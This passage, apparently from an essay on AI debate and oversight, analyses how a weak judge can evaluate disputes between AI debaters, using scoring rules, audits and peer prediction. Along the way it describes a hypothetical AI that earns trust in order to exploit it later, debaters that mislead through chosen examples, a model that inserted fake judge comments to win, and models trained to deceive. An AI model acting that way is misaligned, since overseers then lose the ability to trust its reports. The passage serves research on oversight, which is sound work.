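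Earlier tests from the same company usually gave error rates of 1% or less, and examiners had cited their scores in court. But the company designed those tests to be fairly easy, and its president had acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. If the source in the leaked-data case recognised 85% of leaks, its report of a leak would be about 96% likely to be true with a false alarm rate of 1%, but only about 52% likely with a rate of 20%. A lab that built its record from easy curves could believe the first figure when the second was correct.

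A source's record also depends on how "inconclusive" answers are scored. About half the answers on the three hard bullets were "inconclusive", and 37% of examiners' definite answers were wrong. A source that often declines to answer in testing may have a good record, but that record doesn't apply if a debate forces it to choose. Scurich and Albright also object to checks in which the second examiner knows the first one's decision, because such checks tend to reinforce errors. The same would apply to a second model that had seen the first one's reading.

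Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, accept that fingerprint examiners can be very accurate, but think three black-box studies under narrow conditions are too few to support broad conclusions. They also point out that the field has no standard method. The error rates therefore describe an unknown mixture of strategies, and nobody can say which one another examiner will use or how well it will work. A frozen AI model avoids part of this problem, since the lab can test the same system it later consults. But that system may still use one strategy on the curves in its record and another on the disputed curve.

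### Trust beyond the cases that can be checked

Christiano and the computer engineer Wei Dai discussed this difficulty in an online exchange that grew out of Zhu's argument about Ramanujan. Suppose mathematicians come to trust Ramanujan's intuition because they keep proving his results, and it then suggests results that nobody can prove. Christiano answered that a reasoner can treat "this process produces true statements" as a general hypothesis, support it with the checked cases and apply it to the others. But the hypothesis that the process produces true statements only where somebody can check them fits the record equally well.

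More checking cannot separate the general hypothesis from its rival, because both predict success in every case that anyone examines. Their relative odds stay the same however many cases are checked, so Christiano's argument requires the general hypothesis to be more probable from the start. Dai objected that the rival could end up with a probability of almost 50%, which would be unsafe, especially in a scheme that has to rely on such judgments many times.

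In the leaked-data example, suppose nobody can search the disputed model's training data. The judge is 75% confident that the source's 85% success rate carries over to such cases, and thinks that otherwise the source does no better than chance. The source's expected success rate is then 0.75 × 85% + 0.25 × 50%, or about 76%. That is below the 80% needed to change the verdict, so the judge should still say "real", despite the source's excellent record. To reach 80%, the judge would have to be at least 86% confident that the skill carries over.

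Christiano questioned where the 50% came from, and there is often good reason to give the rival hypothesis a much lower probability. An engineer looking at a curve usually doesn't know whether anyone will later search the data, so it is hard to see how a later search could affect the reading. A lab can strengthen this reply by choosing at random which gains to investigate after the source has answered, so that the checked cases are a fair sample of all the gains it could have investigated.

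This works for training curves, where checking is possible but laborious, but not for questions that can't be checked, because whatever makes checking impossible may also make the source less reliable. A model learns from cases with known outcomes and may judge other cases poorly without any intention to deceive. For instance, the model that Mule and colleagues trained to compare research ideas lost much of its accuracy outside the field it had learned from. Predicting which research programme will matter in ten years differs from predicting benchmark results in many ways besides being harder to check.

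Christiano also replied that a source that is right only in the checked cases is probably not catastrophic in itself, because nobody would be deliberately causing the judge's mistakes. He thought the dangerous case was a process with its own goals that tells the truth to earn trust it plans to exploit later. Such a process would have a perfect record until it exploited that trust. It would also know that answers about old training curves are easy to check, so storing its readings before the debate would not expose it.

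Christiano concluded that an overseer facing such a process would have to learn what is going on inside it. *Evaluating expertise* similarly distinguishes between scoring human experts' past predictions and examining what makes the experts accurate. The second approach also gives a better idea of how far their skill extends. Dai wondered whether the overseer would need to understand a model completely or only well enough to rule out bad intentions. Christiano's answer was in between, that the overseer must know whatever facts the model knows but need not understand everything it does. For a model that reads training curves, those facts would include the features of the curve that the honest debater has been unable to describe.

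## Giving the judge the missing expertise

If the honest debater cannot describe what it sees in the curve, the lab could teach the judge to see it too. A judge who learned to recognise such curves could settle the final claim directly, as anyone can settle the last step of the ice-cube debate.

### Learning from examples without rules

In the chick-sexing experiment, novices improved because researchers had worked out what to write on the instruction sheet. When nobody can write such instructions, learners can still practise on cases with known answers, which psychologists call perceptual training. The learner looks at one case after another, guesses, and immediately finds out whether the guess was right.

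Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, tested whether 139 students who had never studied medicine could learn to spot hip fractures. The students looked at X-rays of single hips, half of them with fractures confirmed by surgeons. After each mistake, they saw the image again, with arrows pointing to any fracture. Nobody taught them any rules. Untrained students were right about 56% of the time. The researchers estimated that the best five students in a group of about 25 could match qualified radiologists after about 1,120 images, which takes 52 minutes. They picked those five using the first half of the final test and scored them on the second half, so that a lucky run would not inflate the result.

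The average student did much worse, and after 1,280 images still scored below radiologists in their first two years of training. The professionals' scores also came from only five radiologists and five trainees. A lab that wanted judges who could read curves would probably have to train many people and keep the best.

The skill carries over to new cases. In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* (Sha, Toh and colleagues, 2020), novices trained over four sessions to tell which of two chest X-rays contained a tumour, and they also improved on X-rays they had never seen. Examples sometimes work better than rules. *Effects of visual art observation on technical skills in novice healthcare learners*, a review of research on visual training, reports that novices can learn to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, by seeing harmless and malignant cases side by side,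 whereas teaching them a checklist had little effect on their accuracy.

Even modest skill would help in the leaked-data case. Suppose that after practising on old curves, the judge correctly identifies 70% of leaks and 70% of real gains. If the judge then thinks the disputed curve shows a leak, the chance of a leak rises from 20% to only 37%. A report of a leak from an outside source that is right 85% of the time would by itself raise the chance from 20% to 59%. Together, the two judgments would raise it to about 77%, if the judge and the source make independent mistakes. The figure would be lower if both had learned from the same archive of curves and picked up the same errors.

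### Chess ideas that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The X-ray students learned something that human experts already knew, but an AI debater may rely on patterns that no person has noticed. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn such patterns from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became better at chess than any human by playing against itself.

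The researchers represented a concept as a list of numbers, *v*, that picks out a direction in the network's internal activity. When AlphaZero plans, it compares many possible continuations of the game. Let *a*⁺ be the network's activity at some point in the continuation it prefers, and *a*⁻ its activity at the same point in a worse one. The researchers looked for the simplest *v* that satisfies

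*v* · *a*⁺ ≥ *v* · *a*⁻

at every move. Such a *v* stands for something that the better plan has more of throughout. They reversed the inequality to find things that AlphaZero avoids.

Many of these candidate concepts were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if that version then chose better moves in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns in human games could explain them just as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games.

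Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn the remaining concepts. They attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its solutions and in 24 of 51 afterward. One improved from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

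Some of the lessons contradicted what good players believe. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further forward, which provoked a pawn move, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the opposing king enough that AlphaZero could give up its queen for two lesser pieces. A judge who knew only the usual principles would have preferred the grandmaster's move.

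The experiment was small. The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, showed no change on 3 and got worse on 2. No comparison group practised on unrelated puzzles, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the lesson may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general. In a debate, a judge who had learned only that strange answers are often right would be easy to fool with a strange answer that was wrong.

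The grandmasters were also about as close to AlphaZero's level as people can be. The researchers chose them because they suspected that only top experts could learn such ideas, whereas a debate's judge is usually a beginner. Still, the grandmasters learned the concepts without a verbal explanation. The method doesn't produce one, and the researchers warn that the descriptions they wrote themselves may not fully capture the concepts.

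### Examples chosen to mislead

Nobody in the chess experiment benefited from teaching the grandmasters something false, but one side in a debate would benefit from teaching the judge something false. Suppose the lab has an archive of 400 old gains, each with a confirmed cause, and the disputed curve has the shape that the honest debater finds suspicious.

| | Suspicious shape | Other shape |
|---|---|---|
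| Leaks | 68 | 12 |
| Real gains | 48 | 272 |

The dishonest debater could show the judge the 12 leaks without the suspicious shape and the 48 real gains with it. All 60 examples are genuine and correctly labelled, but a judge who learned from them would conclude that the shape indicates a real gain. The opponent could reply with the other 340 examples, which would leave the judge with two sets that support opposite conclusions.

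Experiments with language models suggest that a teacher can do more harm by choosing what to explain than by lying. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (2023), one model explained to a weaker one some of the questions it had to answer. When the teacher deliberately started with the questions where its help was expected to be least useful, explaining 60% of the questions lowered the student's accuracy to chance. When the teacher instead worked from wrong answers and false explanations, accuracy was only 2 points lower than with honest help.

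*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) describes a method that calculates what a learner would infer from a set of examples. It can be used to pick the set most likely to teach the right category or the set most likely to suggest a wrong one. When volunteers compared helpful examples with random or misleading ones, they were more likely to prefer the helpful ones if the categories were unfamiliar than if they were familiar. This is mildly encouraging for a judge who can compare both debaters' selections, but nobody in the study argued for the misleading set.

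A learner who knows how the teacher chooses examples can correct for it. In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021), a hostile teacher gave simulated learners only true data but picked the least helpful pieces. A learner that took the teacher's intentions into account still learned well, while one that ignored them barely improved. But *Pedagogical learning* (2017) warns that mislabelled examples may be especially damaging to learners who expect the teacher to be helpful. A judge should therefore assume each debater's examples are the best that side could find, which usually means learning little from them.

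A lab can avoid the problem by choosing the examples at random before anyone takes a side. In a random 100 of the 400 gains, about 17 leaks and 12 real gains would have the suspicious shape. The judge would learn that the shape makes a leak more likely than not, which is true of the whole archive. But if the lab had kept only the cases that somebody found worth investigating, a random sample would be as unrepresentative as the archive itself.

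Selecting examples can do harm even when everyone means well. Chen and colleagues expected students to learn faster from difficult X-rays, so they trained one group only on images that earlier students had often got wrong. That group practised on more images than students who saw a random selection, but did worse on the final test.

The proportion of leaks among the examples matters too. If a lab shows equal numbers of leaks and real gains so that the judge sees enough of both, the judge may come to expect too many leaks. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, novices and medical specialists looked for a type of immature blood cell. When the share of images containing one fell from 50% to 20%, and people received feedback on their answers, the novices changed how readily they said "yes" more than the specialists did. A debater who controlled only this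 proportion could therefore sway a newly trained judge, even if every curve were presented accurately.

### A written guide to what the data taught

A judge can learn one kind of pattern from a few hundred examples, but an AI system may have learned thousands of patterns from millions of cases. In the podcast interview with Filan, Barnes described a more ambitious idea called imitative generalisation, or learning the prior, which grew out of Christiano's work.

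Barnes wanted to fill a gap in debate. Suppose one debater says that a physics problem is easier to solve by thinking about energy, and the other says it is easier to think about forces. Neither has an argument, because each is relying on what worked in earlier problems. Instead of going back through those problems in every debate, imitative generalisation goes through the data once and produces something that a person can consult afterwards. In the simplest version, this is a written guide, *z*, full of rules, facts and estimates, many of them with no justification except that they fit the data. The procedure is as follows:

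1. Collect past questions *x* with known answers *y*.
2. Propose a guide, and ask people how plausible it is before they see how well it fits the data.
3. Ask people to take the guide as true and say how likely it makes each known answer.
4. Keep changing the guide to find the one with the best combined score.
5. Let people use that guide to answer a sample of new questions, and train a model to imitate their answers.

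The best guide is the one with the highest value of

score(*z*) = log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*)

P(*z*), the guide's prior, is the probability people assign to the guide in step 2. P(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability they assign to the correct answer when they rely on the guide. The sum runs over all the past questions.

Barnes uses photographs of dogs to show why the first term is needed. If every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, a neural network may learn to recognise huskies by the snow and then fail to recognise one on grass. The guides "a husky looks like a large, fluffy wolf" and "a husky is a picture with a lot of snow" fit the photographs equally well, but people who know no dog breeds find the first guide far more believable, so it gets the higher score.

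The same calculation works for a small archive of training curves. Suppose it contains 40 old gains, of which 8 were leaks, and people consider three very short guides:

- The *shape guide* says that curves of the suspicious shape come from leaks. People think it has a 1% chance of being true.
- The *cluster guide* says that gains from the lab's older computing cluster are leaks. People give it a 0.01% chance.
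- The *no-pattern guide* says that nothing about a run reveals a leak, so every gain has an 80% chance of being real. People give it a 50% chance.

With either of the first two guides, people give the correct answer a probability of 90% in 36 cases and 10% in the other 4. In natural logarithms, the scores are:

| Guide | Plausibility | Fit to 40 cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | −4.6 | −13.0 | −17.6 |
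| Cluster | −9.2 | −13.0 | −22.2 |
| No pattern | −0.7 | −20.0 | −20.7 |

The shape guide wins even though people first thought it very unlikely. With only 20 cases in the same proportions, the no-pattern guide would have won, −10.7 to −11.1.

This differs from asking the honest debater to explain itself, because people have to use the guide to make predictions. An invented reason, such as "the curve drops too early", would score poorly if people who relied on it kept misjudging the old cases. The honest debater could then quote the winning guide in a debate, and the judge could check that the quotation was accurate. The model trained in the last step is also safer to trust than an ordinary network, because it imitates people's answers to the same kind of question it will face in use.

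### What the guide may leave out

A guide to everything a large model knows might be longer than all the books in a library. Answering one question may take only a few pages, which debaters could find for the judge. But P(*z*) concerns the whole guide, and a claim that looks harmless in one chapter may contradict a claim in another. Debaters could point out the least believable passages, but the judge would still have to decide how believable they were, and a true passage might sound wrong.

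Searching for the guide is just as hard. Developers can improve a neural network by making millions of tiny numerical adjustments, but nobody knows how to improve a huge text so efficiently. Barnes suggested having people demonstrate useful edits and training a model to imitate them, but told Filan that the group had no version that seemed likely to work. Barnes sees the central problem as finding a form of knowledge that people can understand and that is nearly as easy to optimise as a neural network.

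People can also judge the truth implausible because it is counterintuitive. More data can overcome some of this bias. In the example, people give the shape guide a 1% chance, and it overtakes the no-pattern guide after about 23 cases. If they had given it a chance of one in a million, it would have needed about 75.

More data of the same kind cannot help when two guides fit equally well. Suppose the cluster guide is correct because someone once saved the test problems on the old cluster's disks, and runs on that cluster also happened to produce curves of the suspicious shape. People would still prefer the shape guide however large the archive grew. Only cases where the two guides give different answers, such as a curve of that shape from the new cluster, could correct the mistake. People could decide to trust the neural network's assumptions over their own, but they would need a reason, and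 in this example the network's assumptions rest on no better evidence.

A similar method exists on a small scale. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a system that learns concepts from a few examples by proposing rules in ordinary English. It translates each rule into a computer program to test how well the rule fits the examples, and it estimates how plausible each rule is by fitting human judgments. This shows that a system can search for readable rules in the way the formula requires, at least for concepts that fit in a sentence.

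Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. A husky is harder to describe than to show, and Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria missed a large share of what a trained model could predict about peer review. A guide could include pictures and sets of examples, like the puzzles that taught the grandmasters. It could also include a neural network with labelled parts, so that a person could see, for example, that the parts for pointed ears and thick fur responded to a photograph. But someone would have to check that the labels were correct, and that the part labelled "husky" was not detecting snow instead.

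Labels of this kind may become harder to write as models improve. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. The deeper layers may contain useful concepts that people have no words for, or familiar ones in a form the method could not detect. Either way, a guide made only of familiar concepts would probably leave out some of what makes the network strong.

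### A judge model trained on expert verdicts

A lab could replace the human judge with a model, so the expertise wouldn't have to be put in readable form. The lab would collect many curves and experts' verdicts on them, then train the model to predict those verdicts. Such a model can learn patterns that written criteria miss, and it can judge thousands of debates.

A model trained to imitate the experts would also learn their mistakes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that even a perfect imitator can outperform its source only by smoothing out inconsistencies. Suppose all the experts misread the same 10 curves out of 100, and each also makes 9 random mistakes on the other 90. A single expert is right about 81 curves. A model that learned their typical verdict could be right about 90, because the random mistakes would largely cancel out. But it would still get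 the same 10 wrong, and the lab might trust it more on those 10 because of its higher overall accuracy.

Training the model on confirmed causes would avoid copying the errors that experts share. A lab can confirm what caused a training curve by searching the data, but questions of research taste may have no answers to confirm. A model trained on experts' opinions would then learn what experts like, just as a model trained on citations learns what researchers cite. The model also can't learn from a verdict alone what the expert was responding to. If experts had mostly seen leaks from one careless team, the model might learn to recognise that team's plotting style.

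Another problem is that the debaters learn from the judge model's verdicts, so every debate gives them a chance to discover what sways it. Barnes told Filan that a lab could hold some debates in front of a model trained on human judgments instead of a human. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a model trained against an AI judge learned to insert fake comments from the judge into its solutions. Experts who had labelled ordinary curves would not have shown the judge model how to respond to this trick.

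The lab could keep retraining the judge model on experts' verdicts on the latest debates, which would catch tricks that the experts recognised. It could also show the model only the curve, without the speeches. The debaters could then no longer mislead the model, but the debate would have no effect on its verdict on the curve. The lab would in effect be consulting an outside source, and would need to know how often that source was right.

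### Gaps too wide to close during a debate

Critics of debate sometimes use a thought experiment to illustrate how hard it is to teach a judge. Someone from 2022 travels back to 1800 and has to convince a judge there that they played the online video game Fortnite that day. An opponent who knows just as much about the modern world argues that they did not. The judge has never heard of computers or the internet, and explaining them would take far longer than any debate.

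One reply is that the judge only has to find one claim at each step more believable than its denial, which doesn't require understanding the modern world. The traveller could also demonstrate that a battery and wire can make a compass needle swing, twenty years before the physicist Hans Christian Ørsted reported the effect. An opponent who had denied that electricity could move things would then lose credibility. The critic who devised the example largely accepted this reply.

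The critic still worried that the judge might stop too early. Suppose current physics is badly wrong and both debaters know it. The dishonest debater can argue from textbooks the judge already trusts, while the honest one has to replace them with a new theory. But the honest debater can first point to measurements the textbooks get wrong, then introduce the new theory once the judge has begun to doubt the textbooks.

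The reply works when the judge can check something along the way, such as a needle or a measurement. A demonstration of electricity would not show that this traveller had played a game that morning. The honest debater in the leaked-data case also has nothing to demonstrate, and breaking its claim into shorter arguments does not help, because the judge lacks practice. The X-ray students needed about 1,100 images to learn their skill. A debater limited to a few short statements cannot provide that much practice, so the judge has to get it before the debate. The lab must then guess which skills its judges will need, and a judge who has spent an afternoon learning to read training curves may find that the next debate depends on a different skill.

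## Tying the judgment to a later check, or admitting ignorance

A lab that cannot train its judges in every skill can change how it rewards the debaters. If part of a debater's reward depends on a test run after the verdict, the truth affects what the debater gains from each answer, even when the judge cannot tell what is true. The proof that the judge can do no better than the plausible answer then no longer applies.

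### Making the debaters predict a result

The honest debater in the leaked-data case cannot explain its reading of the curve, but it can make a prediction that can be checked later. It might propose that someone write 200 new problems as hard as those in the test. Most of the gain should vanish on the new problems if leaked answers produced it, and remain if it is real. The dishonest debater then has to predict either that the gain will remain, which it expects to be false, or that the gain will vanish, which gives up its case.

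The debaters must name a test on which their intuitions predict different results. They should set the threshold beforehand, such as the model keeping at least half of its improvement, so that neither can reinterpret the outcome. If they cannot agree on a test, each can propose one, and the other must predict its result.

Testing every dispute would make debate largely unnecessary, so the lab tests a random share, which it selects only after the debaters have made their predictions. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes an early form of this idea, in which an AI system consults a human on a very small random share of its decisions. The rest of the time, it does what it predicts the human would have told it to do.

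### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose one debater chooses an answer, the other must oppose it, and the judge sides with "real" in 80% of debates. When the gain is an artefact, the first debater wins 80% of the time if it lies and 20% if it tells the truth, a 60-point advantage for lying. The lab tests a share *q* of disputes, and the test gives the wrong result with probability *e*. If the test contradicts the first debater, the lab penalises that debater by *P*, measured in wins. The lab never penalises the second debater, because it did not choose its side.

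A liar pays when the lab runs the test and the test is right, which costs *q* × *P* × (1 − *e*) on average. An honest debater pays when the test is wrong, which costs *q* × *P* × *e*. Lying stops paying when the difference between these costs exceeds *g*, the extra chance of winning by lying:

*q* × *P* × (1 − 2*e*) > *g*

If the lab tests 5% of disputes and the test is wrong 10% of the time, the penalty must be more than 15 times the value of a win (0.6 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8) = 15).

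Economists have analysed crime in the same way since the 1960s. Nicita and Rizzolli (2014), in *In dubio pro reo*, explain that a wrongful acquittal makes crime more attractive, while a wrongful conviction makes obeying the law less attractive. The two errors weaken deterrence equally, so the error rate counts twice in the formula. The table gives the smallest sufficient penalty, again measured in wins, for a 60-point advantage.

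| Share of disputes tested | No errors | 10% errors | 30% errors | 45% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 75 | 150 | 600 |
| 5% | 12 | 15 | 30 | 120 |
| 20% | 3 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 30 |

If the test is wrong half the time, no penalty is large enough.

Michael and colleagues note that the original debate proposal had the judge vote against any debater caught in a lie. If losing the debate is the only punishment, and a tested dispute goes to the side the test supports, the lab has to test more than 43% of disputes in this example.

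If both debaters can choose their own answers, the lab also has to test some answers that nobody disputes. Otherwise both debaters can say "real" and never face a test. A debater that switched to the truth would lower its chance of winning from 50% to 20%, and its opponent's penalty would not make up for that.

### Limits on penalties

An employer could hardly fine someone 15 times their bonus for one wrong prediction. AI training has no such limit in theory because increasing an AI agent's reward need not cost any money, as *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) points out. But rare, heavy penalties make it harder for a model to learn. If 5% of debates are tested, 100 debates include about five tests, and an honest debater receives an undeserved penalty equal to 15 wins about once in 200 debates. In a short training run, these undeserved penalties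 could outweigh the rest of the training signal.

Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, worked out what to do when penalties have a ceiling. Their example is a home exam in which students report their own marks, from 0 to 1, and the teacher can retest some of them in class. Everyone receives at least some minimum mark. A student who claims more faces a retest with probability

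(claim − minimum) ÷ (claim + largest penalty)

With a minimum of 0 and a largest penalty of 9, the teacher retests 10% of students who claim full marks and about 5% of those who claim half marks. If the teacher can only take the mark away, the teacher must retest everyone who claims any marks. Raising the minimum reduces the number of retests but gives weak students marks they did not earn. Meir and colleagues prove that, when retests are perfectly accurate, no other truthful scheme that never punishes honest students offers a better trade-off. A lab could similarly test a claimed gain more often when the debater has more to win by exaggerating it.

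A debater under threat of a heavy penalty may also become cautious in unhelpful ways. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposes penalties inversely proportional to the chance of detection. This follows Jeremy Bentham's 1789 argument that punishment must grow "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty". Saunders imagines an AI system that writes criticism and is penalised for plagiarism. It might write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because it would be less likely to repeat someone by accident. It would also prefer work in which plagiarism would be hard to find. In a debate, a debater would have the same reason to prefer vague predictions and insensitive tests, so the lab should accept only tests that could clearly go against either side.

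If a lab fixes the share of disputes to be tested and chooses them by lottery, testing does not depend on an auditor's motivation. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a pair of AI agents in which one solves problems and the other decides whether to audit the solutions. Heavier penalties discourage the solver from cheating, but the auditor then finds little to catch and has less reason to look. Agarwal and colleagues addressed this by adjusting both agents' rewards during training, which reduced false answers on programming problems by up to 52%.

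### Slow, expensive and impossible tests

When a good test is expensive, a cheaper and less accurate one may work better. If the cheaper test lets the lab check 20% of disputes instead of 5%, the penalty needed falls from 15 wins to 7.5, even if the error rate rises from 10% to 30%. This works only if the errors are random. If the test always mistakes one kind of leak for a real gain, debaters will learn to call that kind of leak real.

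Slow tests are a greater problem for research taste. By the time anyone knows whether a five-year programme succeeded, the lab will have replaced the model that recommended it. The outcome can also make the reward worthless. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a manager who asks how likely the firm is to go bankrupt. A forecaster who will be paid only if the firm survives does best to say zero, whatever the real risk.

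Some comparisons never produce a result, because nobody observes what the rejected option would have led to. If a lab tests only the projects it funds, a debater can be proved wrong for supporting a project but usually not for opposing one, so debaters would learn to oppose everything. The lab could fund a few rejected projects at random, but each check would take months of work. If there is no chance of a test, a larger penalty doesn't help, because the left side of the condition is still zero.

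### Paying for honest probabilities

Under a yes-or-no rule, a debater that is 60% sure of a leak makes the same prediction as one that is 99% sure. The lab can learn more by asking for probabilities and scoring them with a proper scoring rule. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a 2025 paper on training language models to express uncertainty, calls a rule proper if a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability.

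A common example is the Brier score, the squared-error measure that Kanke used to grade the agents' predictions. A debater that believes a leak is 85% likely faces these penalties:

| Stated chance of a leak | Penalty if there is a leak | Penalty if there is none | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 85% | 0.0225 | 0.7225 | 0.1275 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.55 |

An AI that is 85% confident in its judgment minimizes its expected penalty by saying 85%. Lehmann points out that this holds even if a test is unlikely, since a small chance of testing shrinks every expected penalty by the same factor. For example, someone could ask for honest predictions about ten studies as long as there is some chance that another team will repeat one of them.

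But the rule works only if the forecaster gains nothing else from the figure it states. If 5% of forecasts are tested, a debater that states the judge's 20% instead of its own 85% loses only about 0.02 on average. If pleasing the judge is worth 0.6 of a win, the debater gains more by stating 20%. To prevent this, the lab would have to multiply the score by nearly 30, or reward the forecast separately from the debate.

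### Rewards without an answer key

For judgments that no test will settle, a lab can compare reports with other reports. The simplest way is to reward agreement, but this encourages people to hide what they know. Lehmann describes a computer game in which two players label the same picture and score if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to score by writing "lynx", because the partner probably won't know the species. Two debaters rewarded for agreeing about the training curve would have the same reason to say "real".

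Peer prediction is a more careful method that rewards a report for what it implies about other people's reports. Bergemann and colleagues illustrate it with two agents and a fact that is true half the time. When it is true, both agents receive a "high" signal. When it is false, one of them, chosen at random, receives "high" and the other "low". An agent that receives "low" therefore knows that the other received "high", while an agent that receives "high" thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other did too. The mechanism converts each report into the matching forecast and scores the forecast against the other agent's report:

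| Agent's report | Score if the other reports "high" | Score if the other reports "low" |
|---|---|---|
| "High" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| "Low" | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that received "high" expects 5/9 for reporting "high" and 3/9 for reporting "low". An agent that received "low" expects 1 for reporting "low" and 7/9 for reporting "high". Two honest reports reveal whether the fact is true, since both are "high" only when it is.

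These scores don't use the fact itself, which also makes them fragile. If one agent always reports "high" and the other always reports "low", neither can raise its score by changing, and nobody learns anything. The designer also has to know what each signal leads an agent to expect.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, avoids the second difficulty by asking. Each person gives an answer and predicts how the whole group will answer. An answer then earns

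log(actual share of the group ÷ predicted share)

so it scores well if it is more common than people predicted. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

To see how this could help an unpopular truth, suppose a lab asks 100 engineers about the curve. Thirty say "leak" and expect 30% of the group to say so. The other 70 say "real" and expect only 10% to say "leak". The predicted share is the geometric mean of all 100 predictions, which is 13.9% for "leak" and 83.5% for "real". Using natural logarithms, "leak" scores log(0.30 ÷ 0.139), about 0.77, and "real" scores log(0.70 ÷ 0.835), about −0.18, so the minority answer scores higher.

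Honest answers earn more because people's opinions affect what they expect of others. An engineer who sees signs of a leak will usually expect more colleagues to see them than an engineer who sees none. Each engineer can therefore expect their own sincere answer to be more common than the group predicts. The guarantee requires a large group whose members start from the same assumptions. It covers only sincerity, so the 30 engineers would earn just as much if they sincerely believed a mistaken theory about training curves.

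### Truth serums for people and language models

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honesty without an answer key and found little good evidence that they make people more truthful. One reason is that participants rarely understand how their answers affect their pay. A simpler method did better in a trial with 1,284 people. Some participants learned that they would earn most by predicting what a group of highly accurate forecasters had said, and they made more accurate forecasts than people who had no such incentive. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) builds on a similar idea by scoring each forecast against that of a later participant who has more information.

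Training adjusts language models to the payment rule whether or not they understand it. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction, which scored a model's answer by how much it helped a small "expert" model predict other models' answers. Retraining on these scores restored most of the lost truthfulness of an 8-billion-parameter model that had been trained to deceive, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters. When small models judged answers directly, deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size fooled them so often that their verdicts were worse than random guesses. Peer prediction, by contrast, became harder to fool as the size gap widened.

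This is encouraging for debate, where the judge is also much weaker than the debaters. But the proof behind the method assumes that the models share expectations about one another's answers, or that the pool is large and varied enough for their differences to average out. Other models' answers must also carry information about the truth.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, applied the Bayesian truth serum to a group of answers that one model gave to the same question. The questions were true-or-false, and a user pressed the model towards one answer. After training without an answer key, the model changed 4% of its answers under pressure, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. A similar reward could help with debaters that recognise a leak but have learned to repeat the judge's opinion. But as Mytsyk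 and colleagues say, the method draws out what the model believes, so it can't help when the model itself misreads the curve.

### Agreement that comes from shared training

Reports can also agree because everyone noticed the same irrelevant feature. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, consider students who grade one another's essays. Judging an argument takes more work than checking an essay's length or counting its grammatical mistakes. If students all grade by length, they will agree and be rewarded for it. Gao and colleagues prove that a scheme based only on the students' reports cannot guarantee that honest grading earns the highest reward. In the leaked-data case, the team's good reputation could play the same role as the essay's length.

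They also compared two ways of using a few trusted grades from teaching assistants. Both check a random share of the students' grades, but one pays a fixed amount for the rest and the other uses peer prediction. The fixed-payment scheme, though simpler, needed fewer trusted grades. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) objects that the proof assumes peer prediction adds nothing, but accepts that such easily noticed features remain a strong objection to peer prediction.

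AI models have even more in common than students in one class, and the panels that Hossain and Kohli tested made many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies and with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

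Choosing the surprisingly popular answer did not solve this problem. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule and several kinds of voting with five open-weight models, and none consistently beat a single answer. On a small set of expert-level questions, the surprisingly popular answer was usually wrong. The rule works only when a minority knows the truth and expects the majority to miss it, and the models rarely divided that way. They were better at predicting what other models would say than at telling what was true. Some agreed more often than chance even when choosing a letter after reading a string of random characters.

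Agreement is stronger evidence when the sources make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that consensus among independently trained models can beat a dedicated checking model at selecting answers to reasoning problems, and treats the independence of their errors as the decisive factor. That independence is hard to establish on questions of taste. Physicists who had learned the same idea of a natural theory could have predicted one another's opinions of supersymmetry very well, whether or not the Large Hadron Collider later found evidence for it.

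### Arguing that the question cannot be settled

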